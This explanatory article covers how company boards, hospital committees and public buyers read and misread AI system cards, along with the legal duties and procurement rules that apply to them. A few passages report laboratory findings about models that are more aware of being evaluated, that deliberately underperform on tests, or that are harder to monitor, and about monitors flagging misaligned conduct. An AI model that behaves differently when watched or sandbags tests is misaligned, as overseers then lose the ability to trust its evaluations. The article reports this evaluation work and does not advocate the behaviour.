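# How boards, hospital committees and procurement officers read and misread AI system cards

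## What is a system card, and who has to make decisions from one?

A system card is a document that an AI laboratory publishes with a new model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It covers how the laboratory tested the model, what risks it found and what protections it added. OpenAI calls its card for GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before release. Some cards now run to hundreds of pages, most of them technical. Company directors, hospital committees and officials who buy software with public money have to act on these cards, even though some of these people have no technical training.

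### From model card to system card

The form goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a "model card", a record of one or two pages under standard headings. It would state who made the model, its intended and excluded uses, how well it performed and on what data, and any remaining ethical concerns. It would give performance separately for different groups of people, such as by age or skin type, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. Their worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores online comments for toxicity. They expected organisations to use the cards when deciding whether to adopt a model, so lay buyers were among the intended readers.

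Unlike a smile detector, which does one thing, a large language model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash. The product around the model also has filters, standing instructions and monitoring that change what it will do. OpenAI called the document it released with GPT-4 in March 2023 a system card, and that is now the usual name for a document that covers both a model and the product around it.

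The terms "model card" and "system card" are still used inconsistently, even within one company. On February 6, 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, corrected "model card" to "system card" on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Four days later it added a correction that refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes its full results in safety reports and summarises them in separate model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) offers "essential information" on limitations, protections and safety performance, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. A buyer who asks for "the model card" may therefore get a summary from one supplier and a book-length document from another.

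A risk report has a wider scope than either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, the company publishes a system card with each release to cover the new model. It publishes a risk report periodically to cover all its models at once and argue how large a risk of catastrophe they pose. The card relies heavily on the report. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from help with known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible", and refers readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reasons. A director who reads only the card therefore sees the rating but little of the argument for it.

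### The parts of a card

The September card has 212 numbered pages. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different protections. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted customers. The table below leaves out the contents list and a short introduction, which fill the pages between the summary and the first chapter of tests.

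| Chapter | Pages | Question for a lay reader |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | 2–5 | What did the company conclude? |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 14–44 | Is the model dangerous enough to need extra protection? |
| Cyber | 45–58 | How well can it attack computers, and do the filters hold? |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | How does it answer harmful or sensitive requests? |
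| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Can someone misuse or hijack it when it acts on a user's behalf? |
| Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Does it deceive people or exceed its instructions? |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | Might the model have interests of its own? |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | How good is it at useful work? |
| Appendix | 206–212 | What details would another researcher need? |

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes long reviews of new system cards, and his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows the chapters from the scaling policy to alignment in the same order.

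The four-page summary is short compared with the other 208 pages, but it is hard for a newcomer to read. Its first page refers to the RSP, the FCF, CB-1, CB-2, METR and ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, has an easier opening, with seven numbered points that mostly give the conclusion in the first sentence. Five of them describe an improvement or an added protection. In the other two, OpenAI reports that the model has reached the top level of its scale for dangerous cyber ability and that it has become harder to monitor.

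A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a laboratory defines in advance and that triggers extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes such levels as the points at which a model could pose severe risk without added protections. Laboratories run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, ranging from a multiple-choice paper to a two-day exercise with biologists.

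Anthropic's treatment of biological weapons shows the steps. The company first defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. The tests come next, each with a score that Anthropic considers notable. That score was 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts had averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. In a third kind of test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade the screening done by gene synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well short of the lowest level of concern, which required all ten.

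In the last step, Anthropic judged from this mixture that the model may have crossed CB-1, and it applies the matching protections as a precaution. For CB-2 it relied more on specialists, who rated how much the model had helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. None has yet given any model a 4, which stands for the insight of a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but restricted access to the riskier biology anyway.

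No single score settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, and informed outsiders sometimes dispute the developer's conclusion. Mowshowitz, reviewing the Fable 5.2 card, wrote that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition, usually with good results, and asked what number would have meant the model had crossed the biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the company on biology but disagreed on automated research. In September Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below the automated research threshold, saying that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress attributable to AI and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Days before Mowshowitz's review, METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

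Each laboratory also sets its own risk thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and it rated its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A buyer cannot tell which product is more dangerous by comparing "High" with another company's "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", because the two companies use different definitions.

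**Safeguards** are measures around a model, such as filters and refusals, that are meant to prevent harmful use. For weapons risks, Anthropic lists classifiers that check conversations as they happen, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, plans for responding quickly to new ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. A customer needs to know which version the company tested. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what the general public gets, and it notes the choice in each chapter. OpenAI ran its main tests of resistance to manipulation on the model without the extra filters that customers' requests pass through.

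**Behaviour tests** measure what the model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do. Some present it with harmful or delicate requests, on subjects such as self-harm, child safety and elections. Others give it tasks to carry out. In one, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and counted how often a monitor flagged conduct that was seriously misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developers intended. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra roughly half as often as its predecessor.

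Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates all such tests because it may change how the model behaves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a subsection to evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's main findings for GPT-6.2 Astra include that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the previous model.

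Both cards include some testing by outside groups. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself, with contributions from METR on automated research, the company Dyno Therapeutics on biological design, and Frontier Design Group on an exercise in which biologists worked with the model. Their findings are spread across the chapters by subject, so a reader who wants only the independent evidence has to collect it. The same is true of the OpenAI card, where alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, begin on page 41, those by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, begin on page 43, and more from the institute appears on page 70. Although these groups are outside the laboratory, it arranges their access and publishes the account of what they found.

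A system card can change after publication, and its change log lists the corrections by date. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Two days later, it relabelled several charts that had the wrong version's name on them and revised its account of one safeguard. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3 and expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests on September 9. On September 22, it replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. A hospital committee that had copied the scores into its papers in the second week of September would have been working from wrong figures, and would not have known unless someone checked the card again. Anyone who cites a card in minutes or a tender file should record the version's date as well as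 the card's title.

### Length and form

Anthropic publishes one long PDF per release. A shorter card doesn't necessarily mean a simpler model. The June card for Fable 5 is 319 pages. The September card for Fable 5.1 is shorter, at 212 pages, partly because it refers to earlier documents.

OpenAI publishes each card as a set of web pages and a PDF. The order of chapters varies between cards. In the September PDF, the chapter on capability thresholds begins on page 71, after health, alignment and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later, has the same material near the front, directly after the account of how the company uses the model internally. Some products don't have their own card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda beside full cards, including one that documents GPT-6.1 Terra as a supplement to the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI covers its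 always-on agents, called dots, in an appendix it added to the Astra card on September 29, so an official whose supplier offers "dots" would have to know to look there.

Google publishes a model card, which is a summary by design and better suited to a reader with ten minutes, and a more detailed safety report. At page 31, the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is still on its first category of misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta calls its document for the model Muse Spark a "Safety & Preparedness Report". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares that report with cards and reports from the other three companies. It proposes a better test of a card than its length: whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim of safety, then to the protections, and finally to the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, the outsider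 is left with the institution's judgement and only part of the record behind it.

### What the law requires

For years, the publication of system cards depended on companies' promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The following spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" on April 2 and that it still had not appeared a week later.

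Laws now require some AI developers to publish this kind of information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and a system card can serve as that report. It must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

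New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places comparable duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not bind anyone yet.

The EU's AI Act is binding. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026. Makers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, makers of the most powerful models send a full safety report to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish at most a summary, and only if publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic lists the Californian act and the European code among the regimes its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

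These duties mainly concern catastrophic risks, so a developer can meet all of them and still sell a model poorly suited to sorting referrals or checking benefit claims.

### The three readers

A company's board has to decide whether the firm should depend on a model, for which work, and how much risk to accept for the benefits. Directors rarely choose the product themselves. They approve or question a proposal from management, and later answer for the outcome.

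A hospital committee makes a narrower decision with more direct consequences. It decides whether a particular AI tool may be used with patients, in which departments and under whose supervision. Often the company that makes the tool has built it on another laboratory's model, so the system card describes only a component of the tool.

The public buyer, usually a procurement officer, compares bids and writes a contract. The card is useful to this reader mainly before the contract is signed, while the officer can still ask for missing evidence or make a supplier's claim a condition of the contract. US federal agencies also have a government memo on what to request from AI vendors.

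Of the three, only the director is clearly a fiduciary in the strict sense, someone with a legal duty to act for others. Directors owe their company loyalty and reasonable care, which includes informing themselves before they decide. Hospital directors and trustees have much the same duties. Members of a committee below them usually do not become fiduciaries by joining it, although the doctors among them have separate duties to their patients. A procurement officer must follow purchasing law and ethics rules, and answers to an employer. The details vary by country. In a wider sense, all three are fiduciaries, because each decides on behalf of shareholders, patients or taxpayers who cannot check the card themselves.

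Laboratories also write system cards for readers other than boards, hospital committees and procurement officers. Regulators use the cards to check whether a company has followed its own framework, journalists and the public use them to hold it to its statements, and researchers use them to compare methods. Much of a card's length serves these other readers. Anthropic's September card has 27 pages on the model's welfare and ends with a list of websites the company blocked during one exam so that the model could not look up the answers. The healthcare test results are on pages 198 and 199.

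## What must directors and public buyers find out about a model, and what reaches them?

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are, have no specific legal duty to read a system card. Delaware courts expect them to make a good-faith effort to learn about the dangers that matter most to the business, but they may rely on other people for much of that learning. Federal purchasing officials, by contrast, must request a card or something like it when they buy a large language model, under a White House memo from December 2025. The memo is meant to keep untruthful and politically biased AI out of government, but laboratories write their cards mainly about other subjects.

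### The duty to monitor

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the practice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious legal problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. In either case, shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Allen had called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

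*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved the shareholders' chances. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers had not passed on a series of worrying test results. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, so the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

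Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that management's reports focused on production and business, and that directors accepted management's assurances after the first crash. The court let the main claim proceed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. In both cases the judges ruled before trial and had to assume the allegations were true.

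Delaware judges are much less willing to hold directors liable for ordinary business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger in subprime mortgages. In 2022 it dismissed another against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which hackers had reached its customers' networks, although the shareholders alleged that board committees had not passed cybersecurity reports to the full board. A chatbot that gives customers the wrong delivery date belongs with these cases. A model that helps decide who gets a loan, or that runs part of a safety system, is closer to the Boeing case, because the law already regulates those activities and a failure could do grave harm.

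A board in that second position needs to know which vital functions depend on the model, which laws apply to them, who watches the model's work, and what kinds of events the directors must hear about before their next meeting. The laboratory doesn't know the customer's business, so its system card can't settle any of this, but it can help with the last item by describing failures the company should watch for.

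### Relying on management's summary

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence.

Suppose an insurer's managers want a model to handle claims correspondence, and they give the board a two-page summary of the system card. A director who read the summary, asked sensible questions and voted in favour would very probably not be held liable, even if the summary had left out an important caveat. Many companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for lack of care alone, which Delaware has allowed since 1986. The main remaining risks are bad faith and disloyalty.

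The protection has limits, and the standard example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, agreed to sell it after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who knew little about the terms of the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat the talk as a report that the directors could rely on, and said that section 141(e) covers "good faith, not blind, reliance". A board would be in much the same position if an executive summarised a 200-page card from its press coverage.

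In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a severance payment at Disney, the same court listed ways to defeat a claim of reliance on an expert. Shareholders can show, for example, that directors did not in fact rely on the advice, or that they had no good reason to think the matter was within the adviser's competence. They can also show that the board failed to consider something so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent, whatever the adviser said. For the insurer, that might be the laboratory's usage policy, if it forbids the use that management is proposing. A director who already knew of an internal warning about the model would also struggle to claim good faith.

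A director who skips management and relies on the card alone has a weaker case. The company chose the laboratory as a supplier, and a court might well decline to treat it as an expert adviser selected with care. It is safer to have a competent employee or consultant read the card and report on it, keeping in mind the laboratory's commercial interest in selling the product.

Section 141(e) does not protect a board that receives no report. The board in Marchand was alleged to have received none, and this is the more serious legal risk for a company that depends heavily on AI. A single approval, however well documented, is not a monitoring system. Since a 2025 amendment, shareholders who inspect a company's books have mostly had to rely on formal records such as minutes and board papers. A system card that is kept in a shared folder and never mentioned in the minutes would therefore be weak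 evidence of board oversight.

### What directors know and what boards hear

Few boards could check such a summary against the card itself. In April 2026 The Conference Board, a business research group, published a survey of 130 executives, largely from US public companies. Of the respondents, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had low fluency or none. According to Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, the respondents worked in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, so the figures are these executives' opinions of their boards.

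The Conference Board also found that disclosure of AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose from 1.5% to 2.7% between 2021 and 2025, while disclosure of technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. The 2.7% figure probably understates directors' AI expertise, since some surely know more about AI than their companies disclose. Change still looks slow. Only 21% of the surveyed executives said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise, and 26% said it would focus on training in AI.

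Boards and managers also disagree about who is in charge of AI. In a survey of 108 executives and directors by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, about 90% of the board members said management was responsible for leading AI, but the executives did not share that view (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). The sample is small, but the disagreement matters for section 141(e), because a director can't safely rely on management's report about a model if no manager thinks they are responsible for writing it.

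Only a minority of boards discuss AI at every meeting. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, from the consulting firm Protiviti, draws on answers from 772 directors and senior executives worldwide in late 2025. The 26% refers only to the directors. Boards also receive information slowly. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53% of directors said they do not often receive real-time data between meetings. According to Business Wire, that survey questioned 200 US directors in September and October 2025. A typical board would not have heard of a correction like the one to GPT-6 Astra's medical scores until its next meeting, if at all.

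In the same survey, 58% of directors wanted fewer presentations and more time for strategy. That is reasonable, but it makes them rely more on whoever summarises the system card, and summarisers make errors. These surveys measured fluency, agenda time and the flow of information, so they are poor evidence of whether any director has opened a system card. An executive who calls a board "highly fluent" may only mean that its members talk about AI with confidence.

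### What US agencies must request

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI" in the federal government. It set two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget oversees how federal agencies spend money. Its director, Russell Vought, turned the order into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

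An agency first checks whether the rules cover the purchase. They apply to nearly any language model it buys, including one inside a larger product, but not to national security systems or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. If the model has a free, open-source licence, the agency only needs to make its own checks. Otherwise, it requests four things from the vendor, and may ask for more if the planned use requires it, such as when the public will talk to the model directly.

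| Item | Duty | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Must request | Uses the developer considers appropriate and inappropriate |
| Model, system and/or data card | Must request | Summary of training, known risks and protections, test scores |
| User resources | Must request | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help |
| Feedback channel | Must request | An inbox or contact for reporting answers that violate the principles |
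| Training and operating choices | May request | Steps that affect accuracy, standing instructions, filters, work done abroad, changes made for foreign regulators |
| Evaluations | May request | Bias tests and their methods, scores on clear and ambiguous questions |
| Customer controls | May request | Custom instructions, tools for comparing models, citation of sources |
| Third-party changes | May request | Filters, instructions or extra training added by a vendor that did not build the model |

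After receiving these, the agency has to decide whether the model complies with the two principles. It should also write the relevant requirements into the contract as "material", a legal term meaning they affect eligibility and payment. The agency can then end the contract for default if the vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem. Vought advised agencies against demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work.

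The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the memo bans no particular model and requires only information. The memo will expire on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it. Interest in cards is older than the dispute over bias. Young's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a Biden administration memo that has since been rescinded, listed vendors' model and dataset cards among the materials that agencies might share.

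### The wrong document for the question

An official who opens Anthropic's September card to check for political neutrality will find long chapters on dangerous abilities and alignment, but none on neutrality. Some laboratories test whether a model treats political positions even-handedly, and an official may find the results in a chapter on sensitive requests. Laboratories' tests cover truth-seeking better than neutrality, but not completely. Alignment researchers test whether a model deceives people, but a model can pass those tests and still give wrong dates and invented references by mistake.

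Merve Hickok (2026), of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reported in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a card. The company later published one that acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce it. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". An agency could request that card to check for bias, then file it without having any evidence on the question. Hickok's organisation has campaigned against federal use of Grok, but readers can check for themselves that the word is missing from the card.

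Hickok seems right to blame the memo's lack of a minimum standard for what a card must contain. The wording "model, system, and/or data cards" lets a vendor supply any one of the three, and Vought describes only what such documents often include. Test results and the methods behind them, which are more useful evidence on bias, are among the items an agency may request.

Most of a system card concerns matters that the memo does not ask officials to judge. A footnote in the memo allows agencies to use the documents more broadly when they compare offers, provided that the solicitation (the published call for bids) includes the relevant criteria. An official who wants to weigh a model's resistance to hijacking or the quality of the outside testing therefore has to decide that before the bids arrive.

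Neither use of the card shows whether the product will do the job. An earlier memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), deals with that better. It tells agencies to test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves, which should resemble what the system will meet in use and be hidden from the vendor. A benefits office, for example, would learn more from testing a product on 200 of its own past claims than from any score in a system card. Vendors must allow the access and time for these tests, or run them themselves under close supervision. The memo only encourages agencies to obtain documentation in general, although they should require enough information to assess a high-impact use.

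Agencies have adapted the rules in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is an instruction to its contracting officers that takes its title from the memo. It includes a clause with some requirements a lay reader would welcome. The contractor must document known limitations and failures, including subjects on which the system is less reliable, and write warnings for its users. For now, the department exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

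The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has moved away from the memo's vocabulary. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations objected that the "unbiased AI" requirements in a draft contract clause were ill-defined. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the phrase had mostly disappeared from the final version. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond accurately, and the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety.

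The same clause requires contractors to report, within seven days, a material change that makes a model more biased, less safe or less accurate. That would help with a new model version, but it probably would not cover a corrected card, because the model stays the same when a laboratory replaces a wrong score. An official who relied on the old figure would need a separate promise from the vendor to pass on corrections.

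There is no single rule for which products count. The Department of Energy gives Microsoft Office as an example of common software that may be exempt. The General Services Administration's clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI in them. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that these tools are covered if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. The Federation of American Scientists has found that both agencies and vendors have difficulty navigating the layers of federal guidance.

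### When a reseller stands in between

Agencies often buy a model through a reseller or as part of another company's software. Vought acknowledged that the information available to them then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate through the intermediary. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon repeated the point in guidance of October 20, 2026, saying that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer.

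A reseller can forward a public system card, but the card describes the model as the laboratory tested it. If the reseller has added its own instructions, removed a filter or trained the model further, the laboratory's results may no longer hold. The memo lists information about such changes as optional. An agency that requests only the minimum could therefore receive a detailed account of the original model but almost no information about the product it is buying.

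The Department of Energy's clause partly closes this gap. On request, a contractor that has built on someone else's model must report what it changed and how the changes are likely to affect the model's behaviour, bias or risks. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level, but it cannot force a laboratory outside the contract to hand over unpublished test results.

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must give companies that build them into other systems enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the supplier must also give the organisation using them "relevant, accessible and comprehensible" instructions, which include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Public buyers can add similar duties to a contract by using a voluntary set of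 model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, which cover technical documentation, instructions for use and the buyer's right to audit. These clauses suit a procurement officer's needs better than a request for whatever card exists. However, a company that only resells a model may not count as building on it, and so may not be entitled to the documentation, and users may not read the instructions they receive.

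### Collected or read

The American rules require officials to ask for a card, but they do not show how many vendors supplied one, and a copy in a contract file shows only that someone received it. There is little research on what happens after that. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals in different agencies and jurisdictions, and they agreed that AI purchases need meaningful transparency and independent evaluation, with risks disclosed before deployment. This is good evidence of what buyers want, but Hickok does not describe anyone working through a card or changing a decision because of one.

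Public bodies may acquire some AI without an official ever asking about the model. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees in seven US cities for *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) and found that cities often acquired AI outside the conventional purchasing process. Low prices could encourage federal agencies to acquire AI in similar ways. Federal News Network reported that 43 agencies had signed up within months for deals the General Services Administration had negotiated, some at $1 or less for a whole agency. In the same report, Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology and purchasing official, welcomed the memo but said staff would need new templates and a guide to checking vendors.

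The Pentagon's October guidance includes templates, including standard wording on which documents vendors should submit. These should make collection more consistent, but they won't show whether anyone reads the documents. Signs that someone has read them include a question to the vendor about a particular caveat, a test designed around a stated weakness, or a bid that lost marks because the evidence was poor. For a board, the equivalent is a minute recording that a director challenged the summary and what management answered.

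The Department of Energy already requires an office that wants an AI system to complete an impact assessment before inviting bids. The assessment covers matters such as data quality, tests for bias and human oversight. If the use is high-impact, the chief AI officer must agree in writing before the department awards the contract, and lawyers must review the purchase. An auditor could compare these assessments with the vendors' cards to see whether officials had noticed the limitations that mattered for their own use.

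## How do hospital committees judge AI products from model cards?

Hospital committees get most of their documents from the company selling the product, which is often not the laboratory that trained the underlying model. They read the seller's model card, if there is one, along with security questionnaires, contracts and sales material. Since January 2025, a federal rule has also required makers of patient-record software to disclose 31 facts about many of their predictive tools. The government is removing that rule on December 28, 2026.

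### What a committee decides

Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, divides the work among a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on automation. Its AI programme's leaders come from departments including data science, clinical documentation, legal, finance, enterprise risk and human resources. They review every AI product, whether bought or built in-house, for its effect on care, risk to patients, privacy and fit with the network's priorities. Probably only one or two of those departments employ anyone who could check a vendor's statistics.

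A committee has to decide early on how closely to look. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of hospitals, insurers, and drug, device and software companies, sorts products into four levels by the harm an error could do:

- **Low:** email autocomplete and meeting schedulers.
- **Medium:** decision support where a clinician makes the final decision.
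- **High:** automated dosing recommendations and triage.
- **Critical:** diagnosis with no physician's review.

The guide also tells hospitals to ask first whether they need AI for the problem at all. The risk level then determines how much review the product gets and how much openness the hospital should expect from the vendor. This approach relies heavily on staff behaving as assumed. A tool rated medium risk because doctors check its output is more dangerous than its rating suggests if they stop checking, and a vendor's documents cannot show whether doctors will keep checking.

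### Complaints about vendors, and a vendor's reply

Hospitals spend more time collecting documents about an AI product than judging them. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, brought together 15 health systems to compare how they evaluate products before buying. In CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), leaders of these health systems reported spending between two weeks and two months on a single product, much of it repeatedly asking vendors for missing material. They asked very similar questions in different words: how the vendor validated the model, what its limits are, and what happens if its performance changes. Vendors answered through questionnaires, web pages and follow-up calls.

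*Beyond the Model Card* (2026), by Nabla, a company that sells a note-writing assistant, reports that reviewers struggled most to get evidence of validation, plans for monitoring and handling incidents, details of how the product fits into clinical work, and a clear statement of what the product does and does not do.

Other hospitals have complained that vendors are secretive. In August 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial bias in the decision tools they buy. The California Department of Justice (2026) reported that many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors often kept important information about their models confidential. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that helped. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also reports complaints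 about one-sided contracts and about vendors that refuse to sign the agreement US privacy law requires of companies handling patient records.

Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* describes a late-2025 Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders. Of these leaders, 41% named limited vendor documentation as a barrier to auditing AI, making it one of the top barriers. Eighty percent agreed that vendors' claims are difficult to verify without formal governance, but this figure is less useful because the question is somewhat leading.

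At a CHAI event, Brittney Harrell, head of information security at the vendor Nabla, said that much of the information for CHAI's model card already existed when the company filled it in, but "It just wasn't formal." Harrell also said that a vendor can explain how it developed a product, where it performs well and where it doesn't without giving away intellectual property. That undercuts the usual excuse for secrecy, but Nabla chose to publish a card, and both Nabla and CHAI benefit if more hospitals ask for one. The complaint about missing documents is more convincing than any one of these sources, because an industry coalition, a state law enforcer, a market researcher and a vendor all report it.

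### Labels designed for medical AI

Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "model facts" label, based on drug labels, in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (2020). Their example was Duke's own tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label states what the model predicts, for which patients, how far ahead and from what data. A table of results has separate rows for past patients at the same hospital, patients during live use, and patients elsewhere, so a committee can see whether the tool has been tested at another hospital. The label also gives directions and warnings, such as not to use the tool in intensive care without further evaluation. Sendak and colleagues did not test whether doctors understood the label.

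The line in a model card that states what the model predicts can matter more than the accuracy figure. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that a widely used program for choosing patients for extra care was overlooking Black patients. The program used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the program treated them as healthier than they were. It could have made this error even while predicting costs very accurately. An attentive committee that read "predicts future healthcare costs" on a label would have had a reason to ask whether costs reflected need.

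CHAI's model card applies the same approach to health AI products in general. The vendor fills in a standard form covering intended use, validation, limitations and supporting evidence, and can publish it in CHAI's public registry. According to the California Department of Justice, CHAI deployed its cards in 36 health systems in 2025. CHAI does not certify the products or check which one suits a hospital, though a busy reader could easily mistake a registry listing for approval.

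The health systems in CHAI's exercise found that the card covered much of the description they wanted. They also needed to know about continuous monitoring, incident response, and how the vendor governs itself and looks after data. Most of these are promises about what the vendor will do later. Even a well-designed card is a poor place for them, because a hospital usually can't enforce a card the way it can a contract.

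### The federal label and its removal

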